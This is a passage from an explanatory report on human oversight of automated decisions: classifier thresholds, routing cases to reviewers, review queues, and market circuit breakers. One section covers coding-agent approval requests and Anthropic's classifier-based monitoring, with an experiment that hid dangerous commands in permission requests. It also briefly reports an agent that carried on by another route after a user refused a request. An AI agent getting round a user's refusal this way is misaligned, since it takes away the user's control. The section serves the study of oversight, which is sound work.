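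**Miscalibration.** Suppose a platform sets its threshold at 0.8 because it considers wrongful removals four times as bad as misses, but only 60% of the posts that score 0.8 break the rules. Removing 100 of these posts does 160 units of harm (40 mistakes at 4 units each), while leaving them up would do 60. A higher threshold can compensate if the scores are too high everywhere. If they are too high in one language and too low in another, a single threshold will be wrong for at least one language. The platform would have to correct each language's scores by comparing them with the share of violations in human-labelled samples.

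**Unequal errors between groups.** The laboratory's results for the police software show how a single threshold can affect groups differently.

| Threshold | False-positive rate: Asian | Black | White | Recall: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

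At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds Black, Asian and white people about equally well, but it returns wrong results far more often for Black and Asian people. At 0.90 it returns no wrong results, but recall differs by 11 percentage points between groups. The compromise of 0.85 looks much better, although 1.2% of searches for Black women still returned a wrong person, compared with none for white women.

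The ratio between groups' false-positive rates can mislead on its own. At a threshold of 0.70, the rate was 51.0% for Black people and 11.6% for white people, a ratio of about four. At 0.80, the ratio was more than 100, even though the rate for Black people had fallen by almost 90%. The larger ratio is also imprecise, because the standard error of the 0.04% rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, but the difference between the groups is still statistically significant.

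Setting a separate threshold for each group could bring the false-positive rates closer together. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women gave a rate of 1.2%, and a threshold of 0.75 for white men gave 1.6%. But the police would have to classify each person by race and sex before searching and then apply a different standard to each group, which would be hard to defend legally and politically. An algorithm whose error rates varied less between groups would avoid this problem.

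Even if an algorithm shows no significant bias at some settings, someone has to restrict its use to those settings. Ministers have said that the new facial recognition algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), whether police would have to stay within those settings.

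### Approving and recording a change

Some police forces already restrict changes to their live facial recognition systems. South Wales Police uses a threshold of 0.64, and officers must apply "with a full rationale" to lower it, which would expose more passers-by to false alerts, according to a policy that Biometric Update quotes. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government announced plans for an independent body with powers to monitor police use of the technology and enforce standards. That body could require approval for threshold changes, or at least notice of them.

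Whoever approves a change needs a written record that another person could check. It should contain:

- The exact version of the classifier, the old and new thresholds, and the action that follows when a case reaches the threshold. A number without the version means little, because another version may score the same case differently.
- The harm that the decision-maker assigns to each kind of error, as a ratio, with reasons. If the action is mild or easy to reverse, or if a second threshold sends doubtful cases to a reviewer, the record should explain how that affects the ratio.
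- Recall and false-positive rates at several thresholds, measured on cases like those the system will meet, both overall and for each affected group. The size and uncertainty of any gap should appear as well as the verdict of a significance test. Essex Police had two studies of its system, and they disagreed about whether a disparity was statistically significant.
- The expected number of correct and wrong actions per month at the current base rate, since a percentage can hide thousands of mistakes.
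- The names of the people who proposed and approved the change, the objections they heard, and the regulators they informed.
- An expiry date, and the results that would lead to an earlier review, such as a sudden rise in the number of actions. If nobody renews an emergency setting by that date, the old threshold returns automatically.

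## Sending uncertain or high-impact cases to human reviewers

With a single threshold, software decides every case, including those it can barely distinguish. With routing, it decides the clear cases and sends selected cases to a person. The organisation then has to choose which cases to send and what happens to them while they wait for review.

### When a review is worth its cost

The standard answer is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it as a theorem: refer a case when the expected loss from deciding it automatically is at least the cost of referring it. If all errors are equally costly, that means

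refer when probability of error ≥ cost of review ÷ cost of an error

If a review costs £2 and an error costs £40, review breaks even when a case has a 5% chance of error. Out of 100 such cases, about five automatic decisions would be wrong, at a cost of £200, and reviewing all 100 would also cost £200.

For a yes-or-no decision with a calibrated score, the rule produces two thresholds (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). In this example, the software acts when the score is above 0.95, does nothing when it is below 0.05, and refers everything in between to a human reviewer.

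The band does not have to be symmetrical. Suppose a wrongful removal costs £40 and a miss costs £10, the same four-to-one ratio that gave a single threshold of 0.8 earlier. On average, removing a post is cheaper than a £2 review only if its score is above 0.95, and leaving it up is cheaper only if its score is below 0.2. Reviewers would see the posts that score between 0.2 and 0.95.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly, but they rarely are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong.

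### How many cases to refer

The harm from an error is often hard to quantify. An organisation can instead look at how the error rate falls as it refers more cases to human reviewers. Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured several points on this curve for a program that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. The program "referred" the images on which its confidence was lowest.

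| Coverage | Share referred | Error rate among the software's own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| 96.0% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 93.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 89.7% | 10.3% | 2.6% |
| 84.7% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

The earliest referrals avoid the most errors per review. If the reviewers are always right, raising the share of cases referred from 2.2% to 4.0% avoids about one error for every two extra reviews, while raising it from 15.3% to 21.4% avoids one for every 11. If a review costs £2 and an error costs £40, extra reviews save money as long as fewer than 20 are needed to avoid an error, so even the last increase would be worthwhile.

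Geifman and El-Yaniv's method lets the user set a maximum error rate and then finds a confidence threshold that meets it with 99.9% probability. When the maximum was 1%, the error rate on new images was 0.92%. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the sample used to set the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed collection of photographs but doubtful for a social network during a war. Researchers are also trying the approach in medicine. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a cervical screening program that defers its least confident predictions.

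### When the reviewer is no better than the software

The calculations so far assume that reviewers don't make mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its low confidence.

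Madras and colleagues call their alternative learning to defer. The software estimates how likely the reviewer is to be wrong as well as how likely it is to be wrong itself. With a cost for each review, the rule becomes

refer when software's probability of error − reviewer's probability of error ≥ cost of review ÷ cost of an error

If a review costs £2 and a wrong decision costs £40, the reviewer has to be at least five percentage points more accurate than the software for a referral to be worth its cost. Suppose the software has a 30% chance of misjudging a post in a regional dialect, and the only available reviewer barely speaks the dialect and has a 28% chance. Referring the post would cost £2 and save an average of only 80p. A post in standard English is worth referring if the software has an 8% chance of error and the reviewer 1%, even though the software is much less likely to be wrong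 about it than about the dialect post.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if the time and money spent on review are ignored, the best policy is to refer a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They also found that training the classifier and the referral rule together can help. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to every kind of case and may do badly on all of them, but joint training lets it specialise in the cases that the reviewer won't handle.

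Deferral can also reduce unfairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if reviewers are biased against a group, less biased software should refer fewer of that group's cases to them. They tested this with simulated reviewers because data on real decisions were hard to get, so the results support the principle but give little indication of how large the benefit would be in practice. To apply this principle, a platform would need a record of its reviewers' decisions alongside the correct answers, ideally broken down by language and type of case, but many organisations measure their reviewers' errors much less carefully than their software's.

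### When referrals exceed capacity

If a team can complete 1,000 reviews an hour and the software refers 1,100 cases an hour, the backlog grows by 100 cases every hour. After a day it is 2,400 cases, and a new case waits almost two and a half hours if the team reviews cases in the order they arrive. After a week the backlog is 16,800 cases, and the wait is nearly 17 hours.

Delays can occur even when the average rate of referrals is below the reviewers' capacity. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 cases an hour, and the software refers 1,500 an hour for four hours each evening and 800 an hour for the rest of the day. The average is only about 917 an hour, but the backlog reaches 2,000 cases by the end of the evening and takes ten hours to clear.

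Platforms typically send a post to human review when its score falls between two fixed thresholds, much like the band that Chow's rule produces. Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that fixed thresholds are inefficient because they ignore how busy the reviewers are. The same thresholds can send reviewers too many posts in the evening and too few in the morning.

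Their remedy is to compare the harm that a review could prevent with the delay it would cause to other cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, reach a similar rule for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to human experts:

refer when probability of error × cost of an error > cost of review + cost of the extra delay to other cases

If the backlog adds £4 to the cost of each referral, the break-even point in the earlier example rises from 5% to 15%, then falls back towards 5% as the queue shortens. When the queue is full, the software has to use its own answer, however doubtful. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematical and medical questions with simulated experts. Taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts answered at once, but it made a large difference when they were slower.

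Adjusting the threshold for human review to the backlog seems clearly better than using a fixed band, but it means that two identical posts can get different treatment because one arrived at a busier time. Somebody should approve that consequence. A manager who looks only at the backlog would not notice it, because a rising threshold keeps the queue short by sending fewer cases to reviewers. Managers should track the share of doubtful cases that the software decides alone.

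### Which case to review first

Once cases are in the queue, reviewing them in order of arrival is simple but wasteful. A platform can rank posts by the harm they are likely to do if they stay up:

expected harm = probability of violation × harm per view × expected further views

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Post | Probability of violation | Harm per 1,000 views | Expected further views | Expected harm |
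|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat of violence | 30% | 50 | 20,000 | 300 |
| Probable spam | 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 90 |
| Possible insult | 60% | 5 | 2,000 | 6 |

A queue sorted by probability alone would put the spam first and the threat last. Sorting by expected harm puts the threat first.

Priorities also depend on review time. If the threat is in a five-minute video and the spam takes half a minute to review, reviewing the spam prevents three times as much harm per minute. A platform might still want to review threats first, because the formula treats many trivial harms as equal to one grave harm. Somebody has to set the harm figures, which matter as much as the classifier's threshold.

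Cases near the bottom of a ranked queue may never reach a reviewer, because more urgent ones keep arriving. Review also becomes less useful the longer a case waits. If a post's remaining views halve every six hours, a reviewer who reaches it after 17 hours can prevent only about 14% of the views it had left when it joined the queue.

If nobody reviews a case in time, the software's interim action becomes the final decision. An organisation should therefore choose that action deliberately and count the cases that expire unreviewed. Otherwise its records may list them as referred to a human when no human saw them. If the team kept a small part of its time for the oldest cases, it would at least learn which cases the ranking leaves unreviewed.

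### Holding a decision or acting provisionally

While a case waits for review, the software can either hold the action or take it provisionally and let the reviewer reverse it. The choice depends mainly on whether a mistaken delay or a mistaken action is easier to undo.

Suppose that a bank's software estimates a 10% chance that a £5,000 payment is going to a fraudster, and that the money couldn't be recovered. Sending it at once has an expected cost of £500. If a delay would cost a genuine customer £20 in inconvenience, holding the payment has an expected cost of £18, so the bank should hold it and contact the customer. But if the money is for a house purchase and a missed deadline would cost the customer £1,000, the expected cost of holding rises to £900. The bank would do better to telephone the customer immediately, and release the payment if it can't reach them in time.

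How well it works to hold a decision for human review depends on how soon a reviewer reaches the case. An hour's delay may be harmless where a three-day delay would do serious harm. If the hold has no deadline, it amounts to refusing the request without anyone having to justify the refusal.

Provisional action suits content moderation better, because a platform can restore a post or take it down later. It can also take a milder step while the post awaits review, such as showing it to fewer people. Hiding a suspected threat until someone reviews it is probably right, but leaving up a suspected insult in a political argument may do less harm than hiding it, particularly just before an election, when restoring the post a week later would be useless.

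Meta's cross-check programme shows how routing cases to reviewers by importance can go wrong. When Meta's systems flagged a post by certain users, including politicians, news organisations and business partners, the post received extra human review before Meta removed it. There is a good argument for taking more care with such accounts, since a mistaken removal can deprive a large audience of news. But the posts generally stayed up during the review, and in 2022 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for letting violations spread in the meantime. It also concluded that the programme seemed to serve Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments. The board recommended hiding the most serious suspected violations until the review was complete. Meta has since changed the programme.

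### Confident errors

The main weakness of routing by uncertainty is that nobody reviews the errors the software makes with high confidence. In the photograph test, the program still decided 78.6% of images itself at its most cautious setting. For every 100,000 images, it would have made about 720 mistakes that no reviewer saw. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls these "silent" failures.

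Referring more low-confidence cases to reviewers helps only if the software is more likely to be wrong about them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which resemble examples of both categories, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. A classifier usually gives ambiguous cases a middling score, but it may give a novel case an extreme one because it wasn't trained on anything similar. A separate filter can refer cases that look unlike the training data, whatever their score. This should catch new slang or a broken sensor, but not an ordinary-looking case that the software has learned to misjudge.

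Saketos and colleagues note that a system gets feedback on its decisions only when it refers a case. If it initially overestimates its accuracy at a certain confidence level, it stops referring those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts by treating the system as unreliable at every confidence level, and refers cases until experts' answers show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng reserve some reviews for the posts that would most improve the classifier, but allow only one such post in the queue at a time so that these reviews do not use up the team's capacity.

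Both methods treat reviewers' decisions as always correct, and in both the search ends once the evidence seems sufficient. After that, finding errors made with high confidence requires reviewing some cases at random. Sending every case with serious consequences to a person, regardless of score, also helps, and some laws require individual review for certain decisions.

### Approval requests from software agents

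Software agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks in several steps. A coding agent might edit files, run commands and publish the result. Many agents pause until a person gives permission or other input, at points that *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls human-in-the-loop checkpoints. Early designs asked for human review of almost every action. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

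Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users approved carelessly, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they were willing to object when requests were less frequent and easier to judge.

In one experiment, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

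Chow's rule accounts for the time a review takes but not for its effect on the reviewer's attention. Each request makes the reviewer less attentive to the next one, so asking about a harmless command can make a dangerous one more likely to get through. An organisation may therefore catch more errors by asking less often.

Anthropic's replacement uses a separate classifier to check each of the agent's actions. It allows those it classifies as safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If blocked, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for manual approval.

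The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937, catching about 15%. They did worse on the 116 that the classifier missed, stopping only six, or 5%. Using both would therefore have caught 943, hardly more than the classifier alone. Adding a tired human to an automated reviewer may catch few of the automated reviewer's mistakes.

There are reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.)

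Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A language model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, the 13.6% is low enough that manual approval of every command looks like a poor safeguard.

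*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a one-line command to run a script may not know what the script contains.

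Repeated approval of an agent's requests is poor evidence that the user trusts it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set. A refusal needs to rule out the result the user objected to, and blocking a single command may not do that.

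People may still supervise an agent after they stop approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong. This is encouraging, but interrupting the agent doesn't help if it has already done something irreversible.

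The evidence therefore favours sending reviewers few requests, and only for actions with serious or irreversible effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for these actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The request should describe the action's effect, such as "this will delete 4,000 customer records and there is no backup", and give the reviewer enough time to check it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Someone who has to approve dozens of commands in an afternoon, seeing only the text of each command, is in roughly that position.

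## Automatic halts and kill switches in financial markets

People who cannot check a system's decisions one at a time may still be able to stop all of them at once. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a set limit. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. A kill switch cancels one firm's outstanding orders and stops new ones, and a person usually decides when to use it.

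### The parts of a halt

The designer of a halt has to choose what to measure, what level triggers the halt, which trading stops and for how long, what traders can do in the meantime, and who or what restarts trading. According to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), South Korea's market-wide breaker stops trading in the KOSPI market for 20 minutes if the KOSPI share index stays at least 8% below the previous day's close for one minute. During the halt, traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones. A ten-minute auction then takes place before normal trading resumes.

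Korea also has a narrower halt, called a sidecar, that applies only to trading by computer programs. If the main index future falls 5% or more for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while other trading continues. It did so on 23 November 2026, for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

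| Rule | Measured quantity | Trigger | What stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean sidecar | Index future | 5% fall for one minute | Program trading | 5 minutes |
| Korean breaker | Share index against previous close | 8% fall for one minute | The whole share market | 20 minutes |
| US market-wide breaker, first level | S&P 500 against previous close | 7% fall | All shares and share options | 15 minutes |
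| US single-share rule | Share price against its five-minute average | Bids or offers stay at a 5% limit for 15 seconds | One share, on every exchange | 5 minutes, sometimes 10 |
| Chicago futures pause, as of 2010 | Price jump caused by automatic sell orders | About 0.5% | One futures contract | 5 seconds |

Most of these halts end after a set time, whether or not anyone has found out why prices fell. Exchanges can also have some discretion over how long a halt lasts. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, notes that US futures exchanges must have controls to pause or halt trading, but that the rules generally don't limit the length of a halt.

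### Halting a single share

The US single-share rule is called Limit Up-Limit Down. The exchanges' website for the LULD Plan gives this formula:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old one, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last change. For shares in large companies, the limit on price moves is 5% above or below the reference price for most of the day and 10% in the last 25 minutes.

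Suppose a share in a large company has a reference price of $100 and price bands at $95 and $105. No trade can take place outside the bands. If a rush of selling uses up the buy orders and the cheapest offer drops to $95, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, all the shares offered at $95 are bought or withdrawn. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on all exchanges for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five. An auction then sets a new price.

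According to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2013), the bands deal with mistaken trades and momentary shortages of buyers or sellers, while the pause allows for a real change in what the share is worth. If a company has just announced a disaster, holding its shares at $95 would only delay the fall, but an auction gives buyers time to decide what they would pay.

Because the reference price moves, the rule catches sudden falls but misses slow ones. If trades are spread evenly over time, the five-minute average lags a steadily falling price by two and a half minutes. A $100 share that loses $3 a minute will reach the lower band in under two minutes. One that loses $1 a minute stays within a few dollars of its reference price and can fall to $90 in ten minutes without a pause.

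### Halting the whole market

The US market-wide circuit breaker has three thresholds, set at 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The speed of the fall doesn't matter. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A fall to either of the first two halts all trading for 15 minutes, but each can trigger a halt only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

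The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and advisers from trading firms, describes several mistakes that led to these levels. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, equivalent to 12% and 19%, but these percentages shrank as the index rose. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October the breaker halted trading after a fall of only 4.54%, which the market had matched on 11 days since 1945. Trading resumed, prices fell further, and the second trigger closed the market early for the day. SEC staff found little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified halting trading.

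In 1998, the exchanges switched to percentage declines as the thresholds for market-wide trading halts, setting them at 10%, 20% and 30%. These thresholds proved too high in 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. The current thresholds date from 2012.

### Kill switches

A firm needs a kill switch to stop faults like the one in Knight Capital's router. A market-wide breaker would not have stopped that router, because the whole market did not fall far. RTS 6, the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can stop one faulty program and leave the others running. Compliance staff must have access to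 the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

A firm that cancels a faulty program's orders must also block new ones, because a program that is still connected can send orders as fast as the firm cancels them. A kill switch also cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, such as the share sales Citigroup made before its trader cancelled the mistaken basket.

Stopping a trading program can also leave a firm more exposed, just as blocking one of two paired orders can. Suppose a program has bought $50 million of shares and is halfway through selling futures to protect against a fall in their price. If someone cancels all its orders at that point, the firm still owns all the shares but has only half of its protection. Staff need to know what positions the firm will hold after they press the switch, and who will manage those positions.

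Deciding to use a kill switch is also hard, because stopping a healthy program costs money and the person responsible may hope the problem will clear. A firm can make the decision easier by writing down beforehand what justifies a stop, which Knight Capital had not done, and by letting staff stop trading without proving that something is wrong.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The strongest case for a short automatic pause comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, was falling quickly that afternoon on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), the executive chairman of CME's parent company gave the Senate the exchange's account of what happened next.

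Part of the selling came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale followed its owner's instructions, but together the sales set off a chain reaction. One stop order at 1,062 pushed the price down far enough to trigger others, which took it to 1,059. That triggered another, which took it to 1,056, where more stop orders were set.

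At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, CME's software detected that stop orders had moved the price by six points and paused the contract for five seconds. Traders and their programs could still enter, change and cancel most orders, but the exchange didn't match any. Trading restarted at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

Duffy credited the pause with steadying the market, and an official presentation by the SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2010), also dates the start of the rebound to it. The close timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, because a large fund that tracks the same index began to recover at almost the same moment without a pause. The rise in the futures may have lifted the fund, since many firms trade the two against each other, or some other change may have lifted both. The market also remained fragile. FIA, the futures industry's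 trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting to trade stayed much lower than before.

Some individual stocks kept falling. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had turned. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture under its own rules, but Duffy believed that orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no similar protection. A halt on one exchange can therefore make prices worse if trading continues elsewhere, which is why Limit Up-Limit Down covers every US exchange.

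That danger may depend on the market. Markets Media (2017) reports that the UK's financial regulator studied sharp price falls that triggered halts on the London Stock Exchange, and found that trading on other UK exchanges mostly stopped during the next five minutes. Traders on those exchanges seem to have relied on London's price and waited for it to return.

### 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy led to heavy selling as US markets opened. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close, according to the SEC.

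The rule triggered 1,278 halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

The funds had trouble partly because nearly half of the securities they held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders normally work out what a fund is worth by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. Without those prices, they learned little new about the fund during a five-minute halt. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy trace the halts to a spike in trading combined with a withdrawal by the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell.

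Some halts came less than a minute after trading had opened or reopened, according to ICI, which represents investment funds. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five-minute halts were too short for the underlying markets to settle, so thinly traded securities were soon halted again. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* records that Eric Noll, who ran a brokerage, told the committee that the firms whose orders would have steadied prices often stayed out of the reopening auctions. With few orders in the auction, the new price could be as poor as the old one and lead to another halt.

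### Market-wide halts from 2020 to 2026

The present US market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It halted trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
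| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group, which consisted of the exchanges that run the breaker and firms that trade on them, concluded that the breaker worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the rapid changes in quoted prices soon subsided. But prices fell further after all four halts. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions.

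Even this automatic halt depended on people at CME, which did not receive the electronic signal that stopped the share market. CME staff listened to a conference call with the other exchanges and halted the related futures by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays, which totaled about four minutes. The options exchanges did receive the signal, but about 5,000 trades still reached the public record after the halts, and the exchanges had to cancel them.

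In South Korea, market-wide halts have become much more frequent. The halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth of the year and the twelfth in the history of the KOSPI, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). Half of all the halts up to then had therefore come in just over six months. By contrast, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi rally broken up by concerns about AI overvaluation, U.S. shutdown* (2025) reports that the sidecar, a milder measure, had gone unused for seven months before November 2025.

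On 6 November 2026, the Korean exchange halted trading at 9:03 a.m. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts this as the tenth halt of the year, while International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* notes that other outlets counted it as the eleventh. The KOSPI fell as much as 8.7% below the previous close and finished the day down 6.0%.

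So many halts may mean that the trigger no longer suits the market, as in the US in 1997. The index is also part of the problem, because two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the KOSPI by weight. If both fell 16%, the index would drop 8% and trading would stop in every other company, even if no other share price had moved. A circuit breaker that also required most shares to be falling would distinguish a general panic from bad news about two companies.

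When its index fell 8.01% on 4 March 2026, Thailand's exchange halted trading until the afternoon session, then also asked its member firms to keep program trading switched off for the rest of the day, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026).

### Whether a coming halt makes people sell

Supporters of circuit breakers say that a pause gives people time to correct mistakes, find cash and decide what shares are worth, and gives buyers time to arrive. Critics reply that the prospect of a halt can cause selling. Suppose trading stops when an index has fallen 7%. An investor who is thinking of selling when the index is down 6.5% may sell immediately to avoid being unable to sell during a halt. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

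*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a breaker. As MIT Sloan explains, any difference must therefore come from the breaker. Investors in the model know they can't adjust their holdings during a halt. Those who have borrowed to buy shares are the most exposed, and they become less willing to hold them as the trigger gets closer. In the model, the breaker generally lowers prices. It also makes them more volatile, which raises the chance of a halt.

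In the model, a circuit breaker can do harm even when every investor behaves sensibly. The model leaves out the mistaken orders and faulty programs that a halt is partly meant to catch, so it doesn't settle whether markets should have circuit breakers.

A magnet effect is hard to test for in real markets. Halts happen only on days when prices are already falling hard, so a fast fall just before a halt is not enough evidence. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls in March 2020 appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, but that it was hard to know what prices would have done without it.

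The Working Group examined days when the S&P 500 came near a trigger and concluded that the available evidence did not support a magnet effect at either 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and went no lower, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. This evidence is weak because the index had fallen by 6% or more on only five days since the single-share rule began, and on four of them it went on to reach 7%. Either a magnet effect or an ordinary panic could produce that result.

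A study by the World Federation of Exchanges is more informative because it used detailed records of trades and quotes to examine traders' behavior. On the four days in March 2020 when trading was halted, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halt, which directly contradicts the theory that an approaching halt makes them hurry (the magnet effect). After the halts, selling pressure eased and returns steadied on average. The federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the results.

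*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also covers March 2020. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how an affected group and a comparison group changed over the same period. Immediately after trading resumed, shares became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, although anyone who had to sell in the first minutes after a halt probably got a worse price.

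The best-known evidence against market-wide circuit breakers comes from China, which introduced one in January 2016 and withdrew it within days. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. That year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling had intensified as the fall in Chinese prices approached 7%, and recommended raising the first US trigger from 7% to 10%.

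The Chinese and American results may both be right. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell at once. The US triggers of 1997 were also close together, and the Working Group reports a belief that this contributed to the selling after the first halt. In the US today, the next trigger after a 7% halt is six points further down, and that halt lasts only 15 minutes. A magnet effect seems more likely when the next trigger is near and the halt will be long, but there have been too few halts to test this properly.

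### When a halt gives people control

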